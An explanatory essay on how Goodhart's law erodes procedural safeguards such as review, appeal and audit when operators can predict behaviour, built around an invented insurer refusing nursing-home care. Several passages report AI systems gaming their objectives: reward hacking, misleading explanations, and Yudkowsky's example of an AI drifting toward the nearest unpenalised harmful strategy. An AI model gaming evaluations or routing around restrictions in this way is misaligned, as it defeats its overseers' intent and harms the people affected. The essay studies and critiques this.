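# Goodhart's law and procedural safeguards in systems that predict behaviour

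## What procedural safeguards are for, and what Goodhart's law says

A procedural safeguard is a required step in making or checking a decision. Common ones are notice that a decision has gone against someone, a statement of reasons, human review, a right of appeal, and an audit by outsiders. Governments impose such steps on insurers, lenders, employers and their own agencies, whose mistakes can deprive people of money, work or care. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its value once somebody uses it to control behaviour. Goodhart's law is relevant to safeguards because inspectors treat a completed step as a kind of measure. They accept a signed review form as evidence that somebody reviewed the case, but an organisation can produce the form without doing the review.

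### One refused claim

In an invented case, a 79-year-old retired bus driver breaks a hip and moves from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation. Software at the health insurer compares the patient's record with those of earlier patients and predicts a stay of 16 days. The insurer decides to stop paying on day 16. The patient's doctor thinks the patient needs another three weeks.

The insurer first has to send a letter giving the date payment ends and the way to object. A patient who learns of the decision from an unpaid bill has already lost the weeks in which a challenge would have helped. The insurer also has to give reasons. Suppose the patient's record lists a spouse at home who can help with stairs and bathing, but the spouse died in the spring. The patient can spot the mistake if the insurer explains that it counted on help at home, but not if it writes only that further care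 is unnecessary.

Human review requires a clinician to check the prediction before a claim is refused. The clinician may find something in the nursing notes that the software had no field for, such as an infection that made the patient miss a week of exercises. An appeal goes to a different person with the power to reverse the decision, because reviewers can be slow to admit their own errors. An outside audit probably won't help this patient, but auditors sample thousands of files to look for patterns that no single claimant could see, such as early cut-offs among the recently widowed.

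The insurer in this case is the operator, the organisation that runs a decision system and has to follow the safeguards. The patient is the decision subject, the person the operator makes a decision about. The software is a scoring system, which turns data about a person into a number or class that predicts what that person will do or need. A safeguard's purpose is the protection it exists to give, which here is fewer wrongful refusals. A proxy is something observable that stands in for something hard to observe.

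The case involves proxies at two levels, which are easy to confuse. The predicted 16 days is a proxy for the care the patient needs. Such proxies can be badly wrong. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of medical records in which the best predictors of a future stroke included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records held diagnoses and billing codes, which depend on who sees a doctor, so the model had largely identified people who use a lot of health care. The signed review form is a proxy for protection against this kind of error. If the prediction is poor but the review is sound, the patient still gets the three weeks of care.

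### Why lawmakers prescribe steps

A legislature can forbid wrongful refusals, but it is hard to know when one has happened. A wrongful refusal produces the same letter and saves the same amount of money as a justified one, so somebody has to assess the patient again to tell them apart. The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2026) describe this problem in general terms in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They treat agencies and many private firms as agents of the public, which relies on them to decide fairly but typically sees only their outputs. Outsiders cannot reliably observe how much effort went into a decision or what the operator sacrificed to make it cheaper.

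Procedural steps leave records that an inspector can check easily, such as the date on a letter or the signature on a review. Lawmakers therefore use required steps alongside rules about the substance of decisions. According to Cofone and Strandburg, American fair credit law forbids certain kinds of discrimination and also makes lenders disclose part of the basis for a loan denial. Employment and housing law forbids reliance on characteristics such as ethnicity, gender or age but does not require anyone to disclose the decision criteria. For government decisions, explanation is a core requirement of due process, partly because it helps hold officials to account. It also helps build trust, which has some value to the person affected even when the outcome stays the same.

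Operators have their own reasons to like procedural steps. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws on sociological work on the "audit society", which holds that institutions rely on formal indicators because they are easy to read and to defend when someone demands an account. Relying on indicators brings consistency but risks letting the indicator displace the purpose. An insurer facing a complaint can easily prove that a clinician signed the form, but it is much harder for either the insurer or the patient to prove that the clinician thought about the case.

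### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began with a failed forecast. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls joining the Bank of England in 1968 and working on the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms hold given their incomes and interest rates. The estimates he and his colleagues published in 1970 looked quite stable. The Bank used them as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it steer the money supply through interest rates alone. The new regime began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the estimated relationship broke down.

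Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of regime itself, whereas critics blamed lax policy. Banks newly free to compete offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not preferred, remained predictable. Goodhart saw a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. The historical study *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* strengthens the British example because it dates the Bank's and the Treasury's unpublished money-supply objectives to 1971. Officials were therefore already using the money supply to guide policy when they lost control of its growth.

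Goodhart turned the observation into a joke for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. The bank identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention the law. In its original form, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation. In his memoir, he words the law more strongly and writes that the regularity "will collapse". Most later users of the law have dropped another point from the encyclopedia entry, that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it. To claim a success, they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

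The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who came to the problem through evaluating social programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws" in a 1976 paper, since reprinted (Campbell, 2011). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was meant to track. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some police departments, for example, came under pressure over clearance rates, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints, which made it inaccurate. They could also get a burglar to confess to a string of unsolved burglaries in return for a lighter sentence, which undermined justice too. When managers in an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff conducted quick, ineffective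 interviews.

In the example most relevant to safeguards, Campbell compared votes with census counts in Chicago. Voting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census figures for political decisions until recently. On this account, the amount of procedure around a number is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted, and one has to ask what people stand to gain by manipulating it.

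The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, connects the sentence with examination performance. Strathern wrote the sentence in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, so the popular version of the law grew out of a complaint about a procedural safeguard. She observed that the audits examined institutional provision for teaching more than the students' education. In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), she went further, writing that audit seemed to test how well academics performed, while "everyone knows" that it tested how amenable they were to audit.

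The three formulations differ. Goodhart's concerns a statistical relationship that a controller relies on, and it doesn't require dishonesty. The banks of 1972 were competing, as the Bank of England had intended. In Campbell's, more use of a measure brings more corruption, and also damages the underlying activity. Strathern's is the broadest and least careful, because it has neither Goodhart's "tend to" nor Campbell's "the more". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with the idea first and says Goodhart reached it independently. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several failures that share the name.

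### Who does the optimising

Each of these laws presupposes that someone or something is putting pressure on the measure. Optimisation pressure means how hard and how widely an operator or a training process searches for options that score better on its own objective. Decision subjects can also put pressure on a measure, and most public concern has been about them.

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples of officials and firms arguing that they must keep their decision methods secret because people who understood them would "game the system". Cofone and Strandburg think the danger is real but narrow. To game a scoring system, a person needs to know which facts count and roughly how the system combines them, and be able to change those facts without too much trouble or expense. The change must also lead to a wrong decision. A student who studies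 harder because employers look at grades becomes a better candidate, so nobody is harmed. Canadian banks disclose how they assess mortgage risk, but Cofone and Strandburg see no gaming there because applicants cannot readily alter their income, employment or liquid assets. The bus driver could exaggerate some pain to a physiotherapist, but could do little else.

The insurer has far more room to act strategically than the patient. It picks the data, the threshold and the software supplier, decides how much to tell claimants, and learns from thousands of cases, while the patient has only one. Cofone and Strandburg call the interaction "strategic on both sides" and expect operators to put too little effort into the quality of decisions when outsiders cannot see that effort. They also expect operators to guard against the errors that bring blame and neglect the rest, as when an elected judge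 fears releasing a defendant who reoffends more than detaining one who would not have. Handing the decision to software leaves these incentives in place and moves the discretion to the people who design or buy the system.

They point out that a crude proxy is easier to game than a good one. An operator with a crude system can therefore truthfully cite the risk of gaming as a reason to keep it secret, and the secrecy then hides how crude the system is.

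Incentives alone do not show how often operators behave this way, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that decision-makers may care about sound decisions and that their warnings should be considered. But there is evidence that some operators game the measures they are held to. Thomas and Uminsky summarise a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, which had targets for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, or kept patients queuing in ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but when researchers surveyed the patients, 69% reported being seen in that time. These were public hospitals, so the pressure to game measures does not depend on a profit motive.

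A trained model can also do the optimising, without anyone intending it. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters to reduce a numerical cost, and Thomas and Uminsky point out that here the measure is the target by definition. They mention a Go-playing program that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed passing. They also report a worry that a system may learn to give explanations that people find appealing instead of accurate ones. If the insurer trained software to write refusal letters and rewarded it whenever a claimant dropped the matter, the letters would drift towards whatever wording discourages people, even if nobody at the insurer wanted that.

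### The thesis in steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that procedural safeguards wear out when operators can predict behaviour:

1. A safeguard is a proxy. Inspectors can see the letter, the signature and the audit certificate, but not the protection these stand for.
2. Somebody, usually the operator, gains by meeting the safeguard as cheaply as possible.
3. Prediction makes the search for cheap ways effective, for instance by showing which claimants are likely to appeal.
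4. The safeguard changes more slowly than the search does. A legislature may take years to amend a rule, while an operator can adjust its software in a week.
5. Therefore the protection that the safeguard gives declines, even if the operator goes on following its wording.

The likely result is nominal compliance, where the operator does what the safeguard literally requires without providing the protection it is meant to provide. The insurer sends its letter on time but gives a stock reason, and its clinician signs a form after glancing at the score.

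The argument is weaker where a safeguard is closely linked to its purpose. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a software company that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anyone can buy, and then switches to grades in software engineering courses, which mostly take skill to earn. If a safeguard were as hard to fake as the grades, the easiest way to comply would be to decide well. Much also depends on who bears the loss from a mistake. A lender loses money on a bad loan and will look for that error without being told to, but an insurer that wrongly cuts off a patient may lose nothing unless the patient objects.

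Overseers can search as well. Campbell describes a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and an outside evaluator caught them. Campbell wanted to make such watchdogs permanent, and where they exist, operators may not be able to exploit a rule for long. The formal work also does not support a law without exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) finds that the effect depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed.

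The conclusion is about change over time, so a list of bad safeguards is not enough to prove it. If, from the first day, the insurer's clinicians only glanced at files, the review was badly designed or staffed, and optimisation did not weaken it. Showing a decline takes evidence from at least two dates, with the same safeguard in force at both.

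## How optimisation separates a safeguard from its purpose

An inspector who checks the insurer's signed review forms relies on a link between signed forms and careful decisions. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation breaks such a link, and they describe four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect the safeguards around a decision like the one about the bus driver's care, but they need different remedies, and only some tend to get worse over time.

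### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism comes from luck. Suppose a regulator samples 50 refusals from each of 200 insurers and publicly commends the ten with the best audit scores. Each score depends on both how well the insurer decides and which files the auditors happened to draw. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting the highest M also selects for favourable noise. The ten winners will probably score lower at the next audit. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly harmless because the winners are still likely to be better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. A regulator who knows how noisy the audits are can discount high scores accordingly.

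The extremal mechanism appears when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which people studied it. Among refusal letters of half a page to two pages, the longer ones may well give better reasons, but a regulator who rewards length could end up with forty-page letters, far outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions. In one, the regulator has used too simple a model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. In the other, the relationship changes past a certain point, for instance because patients give up reading the letter. According to *Embedded Agency*, this mechanism is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change is sharp and ordinary cases give little warning of it. The mechanism also occurs in AI training, where, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs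 that were rare in its evaluator's training data.

In the causal mechanism, a regulator acts on a correlation without allowing for what produces it. Suppose offices with long case notes make fewer wrongful refusals because careful clinicians both write more and decide better. If the regulator orders every clinician to write 300 words, the notes will get longer, but careless clinicians won't become more careful. A regulator can also break the causal chain from the goal to the measure. If wrongful refusals lead to complaints, and complaints lower an insurer's rating, a fee for complaining would raise ratings without preventing any wrongful refusals. In another version, the regulator requires every insurer to hire experienced clinicians. Decisions might improve, but the length of the notes would become a weaker guide to which offices decide well, because the offices would no longer differ much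 in experience.

The adversarial mechanism needs a second party with its own goal. That party may learn the regulator's measure in advance and arrange for high scores to coincide with what it wants. Suppose a regulator will approve whichever claims software writes the clearest refusal letters. A supplier that profits from refusals could improve the letters only in the versions that refuse the most claims, and the regulator would then approve the harshest software. Alternatively, the regulator may create the incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a regulator paid insurers for every refusal their reviewers reversed, insurers might refuse sound claims in order to reverse the refusals and collect the payment.

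*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category doesn't resemble what the original law described. Both complaints seem fair. A lucky audit result is statistical noise rather than evasion. The role of luck also doesn't grow over time, because the same audit of the same number of insurers involves about as much luck every year. A causal mistake does most of its damage when the rule first takes effect. If safeguards become less effective gradually, the extremal and adversarial mechanisms are more likely causes, because both get worse as operators search harder.

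### Why operators stop at the pass mark

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator sets a threshold c and permits every state of the world in which M is at least c. Most safeguards have this form. The law doesn't ask the insurer for as much review as possible. It requires a review, and the insurer then chooses whichever permitted option suits it best. In the language of optimisation the safeguard is a constraint, and the operator solves

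maximise profit(x) subject to test(x) ≥ c,

where x is a way of running the business.

Suppose the rule demands ten minutes of a clinician's time for each file. Each minute costs the insurer $3 in wages and leads it to approve, on average, $2 of care it would otherwise have refused. An eleventh minute would cost $5 and bring in nothing, so the insurer stops at ten unless it has another reason to continue, such as managers who care about the patients or a fear of lawsuits.

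Evidence from before the rule can therefore mislead a regulator. The insurers that used to spend ten minutes on a file may have been the conscientious ones, with good results. Once the law requires ten minutes, most insurers that spend ten minutes do so because it is the cheapest legal option. The average quality of all the permitted options is a poor predictor of the quality of the option a profit-seeking operator will choose.

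### Four policies

An invented example with four policies shows the effect of searching. A policy passes the test if a clinician reviews each decision to stop paying for care. Protection and profit are each scored from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Test result | Real protection | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Clinicians reassess every patient before payment stops | Passes | 9 | 2 |
| B. A clinician reads a one-page summary and signs | Passes | 3 | 6 |
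| C. The software decides alone | Fails | 1 | 10 |
| D. The insurer renames the cut-off a "planning date", which the review rule doesn't cover | Exempt | 1 | 9 |

Without a rule, the insurer picks C. With the rule, an insurer that has considered only A, B and C picks B, because B yields a profit of 6 and A only 2. Profit falls from 10 to 6. Protection rises from 1 to 3, though the rule's designers hoped for much more.

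Then somebody at the insurer thinks of D, which raises profit to 9 and drops protection back to 1. The rule now costs the insurer one point of profit and protects nobody. An inspector would find no violations, because under D there are no reviews to inspect.

If the regulator bans D, the insurer returns to B, unless it can find some option E that earns more than 6. Option E might be to pay nursing homes a fixed sum per patient, so that they lose money on long stays and decide for themselves when patients leave. The regulator can ban that too, and the insurer can then look for another option.

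Closing loopholes will never raise protection above 3, because B remains lawful. To get A, the regulator has to write a test that B fails or change what the policies earn. Suppose the insurer had to pay one point of profit for every point by which protection fell short of 10. A would then earn 1, D would earn 0 and B would lose 1. C still fails the test, so the insurer would choose A. But someone would have to measure protection to calculate the charge, and lawmakers prescribe steps largely because protection is so difficult to measure.

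The result also depends on the numbers in the example. If B gave a protection of 8, an insurer that did only enough to pass would do little harm. The harm depends on how well the cheapest passing option protects people and on whether operators can bypass the test.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described the same back-and-forth for AI systems in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about mathematics and AI. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and helps with chores until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalise a list of drugs, it starts to plan research into a new one. After further patches, it considers paying humans to administer heroin, and then running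 an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it. Each time, the AI settles on the unpenalised option most similar to the forbidden one.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern when a system searches for whatever achieves its goal, when it has too many options for anyone to list every close alternative to a forbidden one, and when its designers can't define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because anyone can check that no other square can replace the centre. Chess has enough options, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a chess programmer doesn't need an endless series of patches. The insurer's case meets all three conditions, because the insurer seeks profit, it can vary its contracts and job titles almost without limit, and nobody has written a complete definition of a fair refusal.

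The entry warns that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, yet it also uses them as evidence. It argues that when a law penalises a profitable practice, the replacement is very often a similar practice that falls just outside the law's wording. This argument makes the pattern plausible, but the entry gives no cases or counts to show how common it is.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the argument mostly counts against one way of building AI. He thought sensible people would avoid a design that maximises something and then rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, since it "looks totally doomed". Legislators rarely have that choice, because the insurer already exists and seeks profit, and regulators can usually only add rules to a business that somebody else designed.

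Yudkowsky suggests listing what the system may do instead of adding to a list of what it may not. A law written this way would let payment stop only after one of a few approved procedures. D would then fail, because a "planning date" isn't on the list. B would still pass if the list included a clinician's signature.

### Effort moves to what others can measure

So far the operator has chosen among whole policies. Economists have studied a similar problem within a single job, where a worker divides effort among several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on measured results. They show that a bonus for one task becomes less desirable as the other tasks competing for the worker's time become harder to measure. In their example, bonuses for test scores may lead teachers to drill the basic skills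 on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

The reasoning fits in one expression. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on a task that nobody can measure. Let s be the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. In the model, the best bonus rate is proportional to

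B₁ − s × B₂.

If B₁ is 5, B₂ is 7 and s is 0.8, the result is −0.6, and the employer does better to pay no bonus, even if the measure is perfectly accurate. If doing one task helps with the other, s is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be for the measured task alone.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition covers an extreme case, in which a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes. Without care, the job is worthless. The best contract then has no bonus for punctuality. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is divided between punctuality and care, so the homeowner can simply ask for both. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time.

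The insurer's clinicians have a measured task, completing the form, and an unmeasured one, thinking about the patient. Suppose that before the rule a clinician spent 15 minutes on a doubtful case, mostly on the phone to the nursing home. If a new form takes ten of those minutes, patients may be worse off than with no safeguard. The four-policy example leaves out this possibility because its rule never reduces protection below the starting level of 1.

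The remedy in the contractor case doesn't carry over to the insurer itself, because it depends on somebody who would do a reasonable job if left alone, and an insurer that saves money on each refusal has a reason to do a bad job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is more useful here. They show that an employer can encourage a task by restricting competing activities, and that such restrictions make most sense where performance is hard to measure. A regulator who can't measure how hard a clinician thinks could still forbid the insurer from giving clinicians savings targets.

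In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents. They prove that an agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out, and conclude that gaming is structural and cannot be removed by patches. They also argue that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so an evaluation budget that doubles with the number of tools covers a smaller share of the pairs.

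It is easy to read too much into the word "inevitable" in their main proposition, because the proof compares an evaluated agent with a perfect one. Their agent gives some weight to the evaluator's score and the rest to the real objective, and it has no other motive, so without evaluation it would behave ideally. But an insurer without safeguards would choose policy C, so an imperfect safeguard may still be much better than none.

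### How bad the divergence gets

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also ask when optimising hard for a measure merely stops helping and when it does damage. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between the measure and the goal. They then work out what happens to G if they keep only the options with the highest M and make the selection stricter. At first they assume that the gap is independent of the goal.

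Their answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. A gap that follows the normal bell curve has light tails and almost never produces an enormous error. A gap that follows a power law has heavy tails and produces one now and then, and a strict selection will find it. They work through several combinations:

- If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, the correlation between M and G among the top options fades to zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving.
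- If the goal has a maximum and the gap has an exponential tail, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. Further optimisation is useless but harmless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law.
- If the goal has a maximum and the gap follows a power law, the goal improves and then falls back to where it would be with no selection at all. They call this a strong Goodhart's law.

If the goal has a heavier tail than the gap between score and goal, an option with an extreme score probably also does well on the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful in that case, but becomes useless and then harmful as the gap's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

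El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that strong selection can backfire when the gap between a measure and its goal is heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top 49% of options. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are only a rough caution. In one of the paper's examples, where the goal and the gap both follow power laws, the same rule of thumb would predict harm from about one option in 256, but harm starts only at around one in four million.

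El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user and underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 possible settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539. When the gap between the measure and the goal is allowed to depend on the goal, they can construct cases where optimisation makes the expected goal infinitely bad.

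Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. They also add a "benign" category, in which the measure loses its correlation with the goal but the goal still rises to its maximum. This happens when the goal and the gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4, the gap has a variance of 1 and the two are independent, each extra point on the measure adds 0.8 of a point to the goal on average. If better options tend to have larger gaps, with a covariance of 1, the gain falls to about 0.71.

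In their harmful case, the gap is heavy-tailed and large gaps go with low values of the goal. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal down to its minimum, which is how they define a strong Goodhart's law. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the gap has a somewhat lighter tail. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how the gap and the goal depend on each other, as well as the shape of the tails.

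These theorems fit safeguards only roughly. They concern someone who picks the options with the highest measure, whereas an insurer picks the most profitable option that passes. Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave out adversaries. If anything, an adversary makes their harmful case more relevant, because protection costs money and an insurer seeking profit will favour options that pass comfortably but offer poor protection. But a compliance report doesn't reveal the distribution of an insurer's options, so nobody can use these results to tell which regime a particular safeguard is in.

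### When a proxy holds up

A proxy can still be useful under optimisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real goal, and that designers need to validate a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face. Three conditions make a proxy more likely to remain useful.

A proxy works best when meeting it brings about the purpose. If the insurer's letter has to arrive 14 days before payment ends, the patient gets 14 days to object, even if the insurer is reluctant to send it. A signature has no comparable effect on what the clinician thinks. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) make this distinction precise in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. In their terms, a rule encourages improvement if the average outcome gets better once people respond to it, and gaming otherwise. For example, an employer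 who favours programmers with open-source contributions will raise skill if contributing makes people better programmers. But if skilled programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants will add contributions without getting any better.

It is hard to know in advance which kind of proxy one has. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a non-trivial problem of causal inference. They cite a study which suggests that rewarding punctuality does not make workers more productive, even though one might expect it to. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives more reason for hope, because a decision-maker can learn from how people respond. If a regulator demands longer case notes and wrongful refusals stay as common as before, longer notes probably do not prevent them. To find this out, the regulator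 still has to measure wrongful refusals in at least a sample of cases.

Miller and colleagues also show that a proxy with no causal effect can work if the easiest way to produce it involves the thing it stands for. For example, a rule might require the clinician to quote three relevant facts from the nursing notes. Copying out facts doesn't make anybody careful, but to find them the clinician has to read the notes. If the insurer bought software that could find the quotations, the rule would lose much of its value even though its wording hadn't changed.

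A proxy can also hold because gaming it takes too much effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, analyse a student who is graded on a test and homework. An hour of cheating on the test raises the test score by 3 units, and an hour of copying homework answers raises the homework score by 3. An hour of study raises both scores by 2. If only one score counted, the student would do better by cheating. But matching an hour of study on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. With the right weights on the two grades, the teacher can therefore get the student to spend all the time studying. If an hour of study raised each score by only 1 unit, matching it would take 40 minutes in all, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could make the student study.

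Their general theorem has the same logic. A rule can bring about the effort it is meant to encourage if, and only if, the person can't switch to something that takes less effort and scores at least as well. A regulator could apply this by combining checks that are each easy to fake but that one honest reassessment would satisfy together. The model assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into scores, and that the student gains nothing from ignorance itself. The insurer does gain from refusals, so faking would have to cost enough to outweigh those savings as well. In the four-policy example, D earns 3 more than B, so the insurer will avoid D only if finding and defending it costs at least 3.

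Finally, a weak proxy may hold because the operator doesn't search very far. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result for AI agents called Goldilocks' Law. Even if a proxy can carry only a little information about the true goal, some proxy exists that would let a sufficiently constrained agent improve on present performance. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of detail. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists but doesn't guarantee that a regulator has chosen one. The limits on an operator's search can also disappear quickly, for example if an insurer that never looked beyond A, B and C buys D from a supplier that worked it out for somebody else.

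## What prediction adds

In the four-policy example, the insurer chose one policy for all its patients, but prediction lets it choose a policy for each patient. An insurer that forecasts how long someone will stay in a nursing home can also try to forecast whether that person will appeal. It can then take care over the people likely to appeal and save money on the rest, while everyone keeps the same right of appeal.

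### The expected gain from a wrongful refusal

Suppose the insurer refuses care that it ought to pay for, and let G be the amount it saves. With probability p the patient challenges the refusal, and dealing with the challenge costs the insurer c. The challenge succeeds with probability w, in which case the insurer has to pay for the care after all and also pays a penalty F. On average the insurer gains

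G − p·w·(G + F) − p·c.

Regulators can approximate p and w for a group with two rates. The contest rate is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, and the overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that are reversed.

Suppose two patients each need care worth $10,000. If the care is denied, an appeal has a 95% chance of succeeding and costs $500 to handle. One patient has a 2% chance of appealing, and the other has a 90% chance.

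| Penalty for a reversal | Gain if p = 0.02 | Gain if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,800 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $9,705 | −$3,275 |
| $15,000 | $9,515 | −$11,825 |

Without a penalty, refusing the first patient costs the insurer an average of $190 in reversals and $10 in handling, leaving a gain of $9,800. A $5,000 penalty reduces that gain by another $95. For the second patient, the same penalty reduces the gain by $4,275, turning a profit into a loss. A penalty that depends on appeals therefore protects the people who are likely to appeal. The penalty would have to exceed about $516,000 to make refusing the first patient unprofitable.

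The penalty also gives the insurer a financial reason to predict who will appeal. Without a penalty, refusing is profitable whether or not the patient is likely to appeal, so an insurer that cares only about money has no reason to tell patients apart. With a $5,000 penalty, it saves $3,275 each time it recognises a likely appellant and pays instead of refusing.

This matters even if the insurer doesn't know which of its refusals are wrong, because the formula also determines how much it is worth spending to avoid mistakes. Suppose one refusal in ten is wrongful and a careful review would catch all the wrongful ones. With the $5,000 penalty, the review is worth up to about $327 per file for patients like the second. For patients like the first, the insurer would lose money even if the review were free, since each mistake caught costs it $9,705.

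### How a few complainers can protect everyone

Until the insurer can forecast appeals, it has to treat the two kinds of patient alike. Suppose they are equally common and the penalty is $15,000. A wrongful refusal then costs the insurer $1,155 on average, so it has a reason to avoid wrongful refusals altogether, and the patients who are likely to appeal protect those who aren't. Once it can tell the groups apart, it can refuse the half who are unlikely to appeal, at a gain of $9,515 each, and pay for the rest, even though the right of appeal and the penalty haven't changed.

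Legal scholars have long relied on a similar effect in consumer contracts. *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism* (Furth-Matzkin, 2021) describes the "informed minority" theory. According to this theory, a minority of customers who read the small print can keep terms fair for everyone, because sellers often can't tell who reads it and who doesn't. A known weakness of the theory is that in many markets almost nobody reads the small print.

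Arbel and Shapira (2020) make the corresponding argument about complaints in *Theory of the Nudnik*. A nudnik (Yiddish for a nag) is a customer who phones to complain, posts bad reviews or sues when most people would let the matter drop. Arbel and Shapira argue that nudniks improve markets for everybody, but that sellers now use predictive analytics to identify them in advance and placate them or avoid selling to them. This prevents complaints that would have exposed bad practices.

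In most of the studies Furth-Matzkin cites, people who complained were younger, richer and better educated than those who didn't. Among 225 hotel guests surveyed in Hong Kong, almost 70% of those classed as complainers had a university degree, compared with 12% of the others. A 1975 survey in 34 American cities found that White households complained more than Black households of the same socioeconomic status. Much of this evidence is old and concerns shopping, so it can't be used to estimate p for nursing-home care. But it suggests that p varies with facts an insurer could easily have, such as age and address.

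Some insurers already forecast disputes. Claims Journal (2014) reported that Zurich had built models to estimate whether an injury claim would end in litigation, because by the time the company ordinarily found out, it was too late to limit the cost.

### Learning from appeals alone

An insurer can end up favouring likely appellants without anyone intending to. Suppose its managers want fewer wrongful refusals and ask engineers to train a model that predicts which refusals are mistakes. The obvious examples to train it on are refusals that were reversed on appeal, but those include only the mistakes that somebody appealed.

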